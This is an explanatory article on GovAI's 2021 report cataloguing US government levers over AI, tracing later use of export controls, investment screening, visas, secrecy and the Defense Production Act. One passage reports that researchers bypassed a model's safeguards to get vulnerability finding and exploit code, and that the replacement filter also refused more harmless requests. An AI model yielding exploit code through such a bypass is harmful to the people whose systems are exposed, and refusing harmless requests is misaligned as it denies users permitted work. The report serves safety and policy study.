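# GovAI's 2021 "AI Policy Levers" report on the US government's tools for shaping AI

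## What the report is and how it rates each tool

*AI Policy Levers*, by Fischer, Leung and colleagues, catalogues ten legal tools the United States government could use to shape artificial intelligence for national security. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group in the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it in March 2021. The authors call these tools policy levers, meaning powers or programmes through which a government can push private or academic activity in a chosen direction. For each lever, they describe the law behind it, its history and its uses so far, then judge how likely the government is to use it on AI.

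"AI Policy Levers" has eight authors. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Jade Leung are listed first, followed alphabetically by Markus Anderljung, Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Saif M. Khan, Cullen O'Keefe and Stefan Torges. Dafoe, who founded GovAI, was its director at the time, while some of his co-authors had their main job elsewhere. In its annual report for 2020, GovAI listed nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, including O'Keefe, an affiliate who worked at OpenAI, one of the companies the levers might affect. GovAI left Oxford later in 2021 and became a non-profit. Its annual report for that year dates "AI Policy Levers" to October, but the date on the title page is March.

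The project was at least two years old by then. On 5 January 2019 Dafoe gave a talk called *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Puerto Rico (programme in Gronlund 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*). One slide, headed "Levers of Influence", names Fischer, Leung, O'Keefe and Dafoe as the researchers and lists four questions: what levers the US government has over AI companies, what levers the companies have over the government, how each is likely to use them in various scenarios of AI development, and how this compares with other countries. The 2021 report covers the government's levers and their likely use, and reduces the scenarios to two, ordinary politics and a security crisis. It suggests the companies' levers and the comparison with other countries as topics for further research.

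*AI Policy Levers* came out about two months into Joe Biden's presidency, in the same month as the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress on developing AI for national security. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners described China as the first challenger to American technological dominance since the Second World War and called for $40 billion of investment in AI research as a "modest down payment". Fischer and colleagues cite the commission on research budgets, chips, visas and export controls, but they wrote mainly for AI governance researchers, made no policy recommendations and said they had not fully assessed whether the levers are good policy.

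A high place on the list does not mean that the authors favour a lever. Export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, are third. Yet Leung, Dafoe and Fischer had argued in a 2019 article, summarised in GovAI's annual report for that year, that export controls are a poor tool for technologies such as AI unless governments use them carefully, and a niche one at best.

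### Scope and method

"AI Policy Levers" defines AI systems broadly, as "machines capable of sophisticated information processing", and uses the wider term "AI technologies" to include the computer hardware they run on. Restricting chips therefore counts as using a lever on AI, even if the text of the restriction doesn't mention AI models.

"AI Policy Levers" covers only levers that are domestic, formal, direct and based on existing legislation. Domestic levers are those that most directly constrain or support people and organisations based in the United States, which leaves out diplomacy, foreign intelligence collection and military operations. The report counts export controls, visa rules and limits on foreign investment as domestic because they affect whom American firms can hire, where they can raise money and what strategies they can pursue. Formal levers rest on law or explicit regulation,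 so a private conversation between an official and a chief executive doesn't count. The focus on direct levers excludes attempts to change incentives through tax or intellectual property law. Existing legislation includes laws for neighbouring fields that might come to cover AI. The report leaves out new powers from Congress and a president's wartime or crisis authority, although the authors concede that these could give the government much stronger control.

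A couple of entries fit these limits poorly. The born secret doctrine, the rule in atomic energy law that certain information is classified from the moment it exists, applies only to nuclear matters, and an AI version would need a new statute. Fischer and colleagues include it to show the full range of what the government has done. They also count the threat of a lawsuit as part of the antitrust enforcement lever, though such a threat is hard to tell apart from the informal pressure they set out to exclude.

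The authors began their list with levers they knew from their own earlier research. Leung had written a doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography shifted as each matured, and O'Keefe had published a study of national security considerations in American antitrust cases. They then asked experts on the relevant legislation for more ideas. They did not search systematically for every possible lever, and they say the list is not exhaustive. Their analysis relied on public sources and on what experts told them, and they call their inferences about AI "necessarily somewhat subjective".

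They also sought comments from experts and practitioners before publication. At least nine of the thirteen people they thank by name appear in GovAI's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 as researchers or affiliates. The review was therefore less independent than the list might suggest, though that does not make the judgements wrong.

Every lever faces the same eight questions:

- Which national security objectives might motivate its use?
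- What is its basis in legislation?
- Who makes the key decisions, and which agencies implement them?
- Whom would it affect most, for example multinational firms, academics or non-profits?
- Where did it come from, and how has the government applied it before?
- How could the government apply it to AI, and how likely is that?
- What barriers and costs stand in the way?
- What should researchers look into next?

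Each entry opens with a small table of objectives, legal documents, decision-makers and affected parties, followed by a history and then a discussion of AI. Most of the suggestions for further research are in the conclusion.

### Six objectives in three pairs

The question about objectives has a fixed set of answers. Fischer and colleagues identify three assets that a government might want to have itself or keep from a rival.

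The US government may seek an advantage over a rival in three assets: the technology in use, industrial strength and information. It may try to make or keep particular AI technologies available to its own defence and intelligence agencies, or to undermine the rival's ability to use the same technologies for those purposes. It may build up its domestic AI industries for their later economic and military benefits, or weaken the rival's. It may also try to understand the research landscape well enough to anticipate developments and plan policy, or to deprive the rival of that understanding.

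"AI Policy Levers" sorts the levers by paired objectives, listing some levers several times. Fifteen entries fall under denying something to a rival and only eight under building something at home. The gap is widest for information. Five levers could keep a rival from learning about American AI research, while only one, federal research funding, would help the US government learn about it. The 2021 report therefore identified no way for the government to find out what private AI developers were doing except by paying for some of the work.

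### The ten ratings

The report gives each lever a verbal rating of how likely the government is to use it on AI for national security reasons. The table lists the ratings in the report's order, from most to least likely.

| Lever | What the government does | Likelihood rating in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal R&D funding | Commissions projects and awards research grants | Already in use; further use likely |
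| Foreign investment restrictions | Limits foreign investment in US companies | Already in use; further use likely |
| Export controls | Limits the export of particular technologies | Already in use; further use likely |
| Visa vetting | Limits visas, particularly for students and workers in key industries | Already in use to a limited extent; further use plausible |
| Expanded visa pathways | Grants more visas, particularly to workers in key industries | Major reforms unlikely; targeted changes depend on politics and the administration |
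| Secrecy orders | Stops the disclosure of information in patent applications | Some chance of isolated use already; extensive use highly unlikely outside national security crises |
| Prepublication screening | Reviews papers, on a voluntary basis, for harmful information | Unlikely outside a substantial rise in national security concerns |
| Defense Production Act | Requires companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely outside a substantial rise in national security concerns |
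| Antitrust enforcement | Constrains companies with market power, or holds back from doing so | Unlikely for uses directly motivated by national security |
| Born secret doctrine | Classifies in advance all information about making a class of technology | Very unlikely outside a substantial rise in national security concerns |

The top four ratings largely describe what the government was already doing. It was funding AI research, blocking Chinese purchases of chip companies, restricting exports and delaying visas, and "AI Policy Levers" predicted that it would continue. The lower ratings are more speculative because there was no confirmed use of those tools on AI to base them on.

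The ranking is also, in effect, a forecast that the US government would spend money and tighten border controls long before it gave orders to its own AI industry. The top five levers either provide funding or work at the border, where they apply to foreign investors, buyers and applicants. The bottom five apply directly to American companies and researchers, telling them what to keep secret, what to produce or how to do business. These are the only five for which "AI Policy Levers" lists backlash from private AI actors as a likely drawback.

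### What the ratings rest on

Fischer and colleagues base the ratings largely on how well the government could justify each lever on national security grounds. Many of the levers are hard to use in ordinary peacetime without substantial political damage, but they become easier to use in a perceived crisis, some much more so than others.

In assessing costs, "AI Policy Levers" draws three contrasts with the Cold War, when the government created many of these levers to compete with the Soviet Union. First, powerful technology companies now lead the research, where government programmes and universities once did. Second, the federal share of American research spending fell from 65% in 1960 to 24% in 2016, and the report puts the share for semiconductors at about 4%. Third, a company that dislikes an order can sue, move abroad, threaten to move, or arrange its operations to escape American jurisdiction.

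The leading countries in AI and chips, including China, also depend on one another for trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. Restrictions on trade and visas therefore do more harm to American firms, which rely on foreign inputs and staff. "AI Policy Levers" still rates export controls, investment restrictions and visa vetting among the levers the government is most likely to use, so its authors evidently thought the government would accept that harm.

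The last contrast concerns openness. AI researchers publish quickly and across borders, whereas classified government work for a time dominated nuclear physics and cryptography. This openness is a major reason for the low ratings given to secrecy orders, prepublication screening and the born secret doctrine, which all conflict with the field's habit of posting results online almost at once. It is also the least secure of the three premises, since companies can stop publishing whenever they see an advantage in doing so. "AI Policy Levers" notes that it hardly holds for semiconductors, where private industry does most of the research and publishes little of it.

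### Why the ratings are hard to score

The first problem in checking the ratings in "AI Policy Levers" against later events is that the report doesn't give numerical probabilities for terms such as "unlikely". A common measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event rated "unlikely" occurs, the score is 0.81 if the term means 10%, but about 0.42 if it means 35%.

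The ratings have no time frame either. The government may be unlikely to use a lever within two years but almost certain to use it within twenty, and "further use likely" can never be proved wrong, since the use may always come later. It is also unclear when the forecasts start. The report still describes the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 as pending, although Congress had enacted it on 1 January 2021, so parts of the analysis must be older than the cover date.

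The biggest problem with the ratings is that they depend on undefined conditions. "AI Policy Levers" rates use of prepublication screening, the Defense Production Act and the born secret doctrine as unlikely only if there is no "substantial rise in national security concerns", and extensive use of secrecy orders as unlikely only outside a "crisis". It also says that antitrust action for security purposes would need "significantly heightened" concerns. A rating looks right if the government doesn't use the tool, but if the government does use it, a defender can reply that concern must have risen and cite that use as proof. Testing the ratings therefore requires a sign of heightened concern that is separate from the use of the tools.

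A conditional rating is also only part of a forecast. The overall chance that the government uses a lever is

P(use) = P(use | rise) × P(rise) + P(use | no rise) × (1 − P(rise)),

where "rise" stands for a substantial rise in concern. The authors speak mainly to P(use | no rise), imply that P(use | rise) is higher, and give no estimate of P(rise). Suppose the chance of use is 5% without a rise and 40% with one, and that a rise is as likely as not. The overall chance is then 22.5%, more than four times the figure that "unlikely" seemed to describe. With a national commission warning about China that very month, a rise in concern was hardly a remote possibility.

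The ratings cover only uses with an explicit national security motive, so an antitrust suit brought to protect consumers would not be evidence against them, even if it broke up a leading AI company. The order of the levers is easier to test, because a general rise in concern should make most of them more likely to be used without necessarily changing their order. The ranking can be compared with a record of which levers the government later used on AI, how heavily, and for what stated reason.

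## Research funding, foreign investment, export controls and visas

### Research funding

The federal government can steer research by funding it, but how much control it has depends on the agency. The National Science Foundation (NSF) exerts little. It invites proposals, independent experts judge them on scientific merit and wider benefit, and its staff have little discretion to overrule those experts. Once a project is funded, the researcher has full responsibility for it. Fischer and colleagues put the NSF's 2019 budget at about $8.1 billion. That was 4.3% of federal research spending but 14% of the spending on basic research, and most of it went to universities.

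The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had $3.4 billion that year, works in almost the opposite way. Its programme managers start from a technical goal, recruit universities or companies to pursue it, check their progress against preset milestones and influence the technical direction throughout. Many of the projects are secret. When the Defense Department buys a new weapon or software system, it specifies the performance it wants in a contract and usually has less influence than DARPA would over how the contractor achieves it.

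The government seldom owns the results of the research it funds. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can patent what they invent with federal money. In defence contracts, the government keeps at least a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. Its rights to technical data depend on who paid for the development. It can share the data freely if it paid the whole cost, but only within government if the contractor did. If they split the cost, it can use the data for any government purpose, including giving them to another contractor.

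An agency that places few conditions on its grants may have no grounds to object to how the money is spent. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI in federal grantmaking, describes housing officials who used a federal grant to buy cameras with facial recognition. Members of Congress demanded that the funding agency step in, but the officials had broken no rules because the programme didn't prohibit AI tools.

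Federal funding for AI research was small in 2021. The White House asked for about $1 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, a third of it for neighbouring fields such as robotics and cybersecurity. Congress provided about $150 million more than that, and the White House added another $400 million in its next request. The NSCAI wanted $32 billion a year by 2026, but Congress never came close to providing that much. For fiscal year 2026 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused and gave it about $8.75 billion, which is less than it had in 2019 after adjusting for inflation.

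The big increase in funding went to chip factories instead. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies and $11 billion for Commerce Department research programmes. The NSCAI had asked for an extra $12 billion for chip research over about five years, so Congress roughly met that request and provided more than three times as much for factories. Even this is modest compared with private budgets, as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. Federal money can influence where a company builds a factory, or support research that companies neglect, but it can't determine how fast frontier AI advances.

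In August 2025 the government agreed to convert some of these subsidies into a 9.9% stake in Intel, the largest American chipmaker. It would pay $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for defence. Fischer and colleagues had described official efforts to get Intel to build a secure factory of this kind, but they expected the government to act as a funder and customer. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its formal influence is slight. Its informal influence may be larger, because it also regulates Intel's exports.

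### Foreign investment in both directions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The treasury secretary chairs it, and it can recommend that the president block a deal or undo a completed one. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975, during a surge of investment from oil-producing countries. The president gained the power to block deals in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor. Chips have remained a main concern. Barack Obama stopped a Chinese purchase of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, in 2016, and Donald Trump stopped the sale of the chipmaker Lattice the next year.

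Until 2018 the committee could review only investments that might give a foreigner control of a business. A Pentagon study had warned that Chinese investors were avoiding review through joint ventures, minority stakes and early investments in start-ups. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act closed much of the gap. The committee can now review a minority stake in a company that develops critical technology, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data on Americans, but only if the stake gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

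The 2018 law defines critical technology by reference to the export control lists, so whenever the Commerce Department adds a technology to its list, it also widens the committee's reach. Fischer and colleagues therefore thought the future of investment screening depended on what Commerce decided about AI. They doubted that screening would do more good than harm in the long run, because it blocks only one channel of technology transfer and deprives American start-ups of capital. The government has still kept screening investments, even very small ones. In January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo to give up chip assets it had bought for about $3 million, citing the company's control by a Chinese citizen.

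"AI Policy Levers" covers foreign investment in the United States but not American investment abroad. In August 2023 President Joe Biden ordered controls on American investment abroad, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. The concern is more about the management help, contacts and prestige that American venture capitalists bring than about their money, since China has its own.

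For AI, the rules depend on a system's purpose and the amount of computing used to train it. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences. They must report investments in companies developing models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The ban can also cover AI meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, regardless of how much computing was used to train it.

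Biden based the order on a 1977 law that gives the president economic powers in a declared national emergency. "AI Policy Levers" excluded crisis authority, so its method could hardly have found this lever. In December 2025 Congress wrote outbound controls into the annual defence act and extended them to more technologies and countries, so they no longer rest on emergency powers alone.

### Export controls

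The Commerce Department keeps an export control list of civilian goods that also have military uses, described by their technical specifications. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. A separate Entity List names organisations that need special scrutiny. By 2021 it included the Chinese technology company Huawei, China's national supercomputing centres and AI companies that had helped the Chinese government monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

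The controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical data to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to China. This rule, known as the "deemed export" rule, means that export law also affects whom a laboratory can hire.

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues found that the list placed strict controls on field-programmable gate arrays, which buyers can reconfigure after manufacture, but "only minimally" strict ones on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are used for most AI training. Commerce was then focusing more on software. In November 2018 it asked for comments on controlling 14 categories of technology, and the AI category covered most of the field, from neural networks to speech recognition and game playing. Many companies and researchers objected, and an official promised a much shorter list. By early 2021,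 the only new control aimed at AI covered a type of software for analysing satellite images. Fischer and colleagues said it remained to be seen whether new controls would cover AI and chips.

On 7 October 2022, 19 months after the report, Commerce began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse them. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly and so fell below the rule's threshold. Commerce changed the threshold in October 2023 to cover them, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

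In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. It was also the first rule to control model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, and it covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule and replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists options including a stricter worldwide licensing system and targeted controls on smuggling hotspots.

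Chip policy towards China then changed direction. In April 2025 Commerce stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. In August it let them resume after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, and its competitor AMD made a similar deal. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and a January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. The reason for the control was the danger of a rival's army using the chips, and a revenue share does not reduce that danger. Supporters of the sales argue, perhaps rightly, that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

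### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce controlled two models with a private letter, rather than the public list the diffusion rule would have used. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyberdefence. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

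On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, attributes the order to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, citing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

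Commerce can privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, without first adding the item to the public list. It had often done this for chip sales to specific Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order to Anthropic was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national worldwide and models that had faced no export restrictions before. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

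The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including one of its smallest, reproduced the exploit, and that Commerce's own testers found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account, but it is far more specific than anything the government published.

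The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports, and access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

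On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the order made the government's supposedly voluntary framework for frontier models compulsory in practice, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it remained unclear which models it covered. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a co-author of the 2021 study who later advised the Biden administration, told Politico that this was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

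The 2021 ranking separates border tools from orders to American companies, but the Anthropic order acted as both. The law counts access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so an export control was enough to take an American product away from American customers.

Encryption researchers fought a similar licensing system in the 1990s. Export rules stopped Daniel Bernstein from publishing an encryption algorithm and a program that used it. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules were an "impermissible prior restraint on speech", meaning that they required people to get the government's permission before publishing. He won in the district court and then, in 1999, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court. The case never reached the Supreme Court, although Fischer and colleagues write that it did. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, the government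 loosened its rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003. The appeal victory is therefore a much weaker precedent than the 2021 report suggests.

Bernstein's argument also fits the Anthropic order poorly, because he wanted to publish code for others to read, while Anthropic was selling access to a service and keeping the weights secret. The argument is more promising for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Even so, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls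 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out a practical limit on export controls, which work only at certain chokepoints because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

### Visas

The US government can use its control over who enters the country to keep knowledge from a rival or to bring in talent. Fischer and colleagues treat these as two levers, visa vetting and expanded visa pathways, and the second partly counteracts the first.

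Visa vetting relies on export law. Consular officers use a classified Technology Alert List. A leaked version from 2002 already included neural networks and speech processing. When an applicant plans to study or work in a listed field, officers can refuse the visa if they have reasonable grounds to believe the applicant will break export rules. The government doesn't publish how often this happens. In May 2020 Trump also suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy.

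The best argument for vetting visa applicants is that it can help protect tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside experts and can't easily write down. Such knowledge is especially important in chipmaking. Taiwan built its chip industry with engineers who had earned doctorates in the United States. The argument against vetting is that most large-scale theft happens through hacking or company acquisitions, and that slow, unpredictable vetting discourages the many applicants who pose no risk.

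The historical model for expanding immigration pathways is Operation Paperclip, which brought about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States after the Second World War, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. The milder options for AI in 2021 included raising the limits on green cards and on H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers, and making it easier for foreign graduates to stay. In a 2019 survey, nearly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research there. But green cards might not keep every foreign researcher in the country. The China analyst Matt Sheehan argued that Chinese researchers who held them could feel freer to try working in China, knowing that they could return to the United States.

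The Biden administration used visa policy both to restrict and to attract foreign researchers. It kept the 2020 ban on some Chinese researchers, but it also clarified the rules for "extraordinary ability" visas in 2022. In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden told agencies to speed up visas for AI experts. As *AI Policy Levers* had predicted, Congress passed no major immigration reform.

Trump's second administration has been less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

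In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. He used the same power to suspend entry that he had used against Chinese researchers in 2020. Another rule, in force since February 2026, favours better-paid applicants in the H-1B lottery. A large AI company can afford both the fee and the salaries. Universities are exempt from the lottery but not from the fee, which can exceed a junior researcher's annual pay.

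## Secrecy, publication review, the Defense Production Act and antitrust

Fischer and colleagues expected the government to make little use of the five levers that act directly on American companies and researchers. They have been mostly right about secrecy and publication review. Their forecast for the Defense Production Act proved wrong within three years, unless concern about AI had by then risen enough to meet the condition they had attached to it.

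### Secrecy orders and the born secret doctrine

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order that withholds the patent and the publication if disclosure would harm national security. Its commissioner uses a classified list of technologies to help identify sensitive applications and refers them to a defence agency. A secrecy order often also forbids the inventor to sell or license the invention to anyone except the government. The order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner can keep renewing it. An inventor who breaks it risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

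In 2020, 5,915 secrecy orders were in effect, up from 5,878 the year before, but Fischer and colleagues count only 21 on private inventors. Inventors can claim compensation but rarely get it. A secret invention has no market, so its inventor can't easily show how much money the order has cost.

The main weakness of secrecy orders for AI is that they apply only to patent applications, and AI researchers often put their results online before they file one. Orders suit the more secretive chip industry better, because it relies heavily on patents. Fischer and colleagues thought a few orders on AI might already exist, but nobody outside the government can easily check, since the orders themselves would be secret.

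The born secret doctrine goes much further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically classifies information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel, even if a private researcher works it out without government help. The best-known court test came in 1979, when the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written using public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar information. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

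Fischer and colleagues thought Congress very unlikely to extend the doctrine to AI. The 1946 law continued the secrecy under which the government had developed nuclear science during the war, whereas an AI version would impose secrecy on private companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It asked for long-term contracts and priority access to supplies, but did not propose classifying all private research in the field. A month later the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI. This is one participant's account of a private meeting, and the administration never published such a plan.

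### Publication review

The government can attach secrecy conditions to research it funds. Under a 1985 presidential directive, basic research should stay largely unrestricted, but agencies should consider before awarding a grant whether the work needs to be classified. For research without federal money, Fischer and colleagues considered only a voluntary system, in which researchers would send drafts to an official body that could recommend changes or ask them not to publish.

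Their model was the review of cryptography papers by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. When university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, the NSA first tried pressure. In 1977 its officials told the National Science Foundation that the law gave the agency exclusive control of cryptography research, then backed down when a programme director challenged them. An NSA employee also warned the organisers of a conference that presenting encryption papers could break export law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency sought secrecy orders on two cryptographers' patent applications, and withdrew both after public protests.

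A group of academics and NSA staff then worked out a voluntary review system, with one member dissenting. From the early 1980s, the NSA could invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It asked for few papers, usually requested only minor changes, if any, and sometimes helped researchers avoid secrecy orders.

A leak in 1989 showed the limits of the system. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption that also discussed the inner workings of an algorithm behind the government's encryption standard. The NSA demanded that Xerox suppress the paper, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers objected and leaked it, the computer scientist John Gilmore distributed it, and the NSA withdrew its demand.

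Fischer and colleagues thought AI would be harder still to screen, because the field was larger, its researchers published faster, and they disagreed about whether any of their papers were dangerous. Leading companies have since become much less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and computing budget, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Companies still publish safety research, scientific results and long descriptions of how they tested each model, and developers of open-weight models often reveal more about their methods. But the leading American companies now usually keep their most valuable training techniques as trade secrets. A culture of openness would therefore be less of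 an obstacle to government screening than in 2021, but screeners would also find fewer sensitive papers to stop.

The government has turned to screening models instead. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a broader voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November 2026 *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

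Screening models is more practical than screening papers because only a few companies make frontier models, and a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can delay or withdraw a model. Nobody could withdraw Merkle's paper once it was out. But the pressure behind the two voluntary systems is similar. The NSA had threatened researchers with export law and secrecy orders before it offered them voluntary review. Ten days after the 2026 order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate.

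### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and has since widened its definition of "national defence" to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Three parts of it remain important:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders.
- Title III lets the government expand the supply of critical goods through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and equipment for private factories.
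- Title VII contains a mixture of other powers, including the merger reviews that CFIUS carries out, a volunteer reserve of executives, voluntary agreements among companies, and the power to demand information from industry.

Fischer and colleagues found it "difficult to imagine" how the government would use Titles I and III on AI software, because it normally uses them when it needs more of something. They thought it more plausible that the government would use them for hardware, for example to order specialised chips or priority access to a private data centre. In March 2023 President Joe Biden used Title III in the way they expected, to support American production of circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

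"AI Policy Levers" discussed merger review and the volunteer reserve under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. The reserve was underfunded and poorly run even during the Cold War, and few AI researchers seemed likely to join it. The report did not discuss Title VII's power to demand information, which officials had long used to survey industries such as shipbuilding. This omission was serious because the report had found few ways for the government to learn about private AI research.

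Biden used that power in his executive order of 30 October 2023, 31 months after the report. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to describe its training activities, how it protected the model weights, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order did not require anyone to get approval before training or releasing a model.

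Companies began reporting in early 2024, and in September Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power to be used for checking industrial capacity, not for supervising a new technology in peacetime. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. That ended the reporting requirement, but the power behind it stayed in the Act. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

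The Defense Production Act's main powers were due to expire in September 2025. Five months later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use them against Anthropic, so the Pentagon evidently thought they were still in force.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes it, relying largely on undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

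In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

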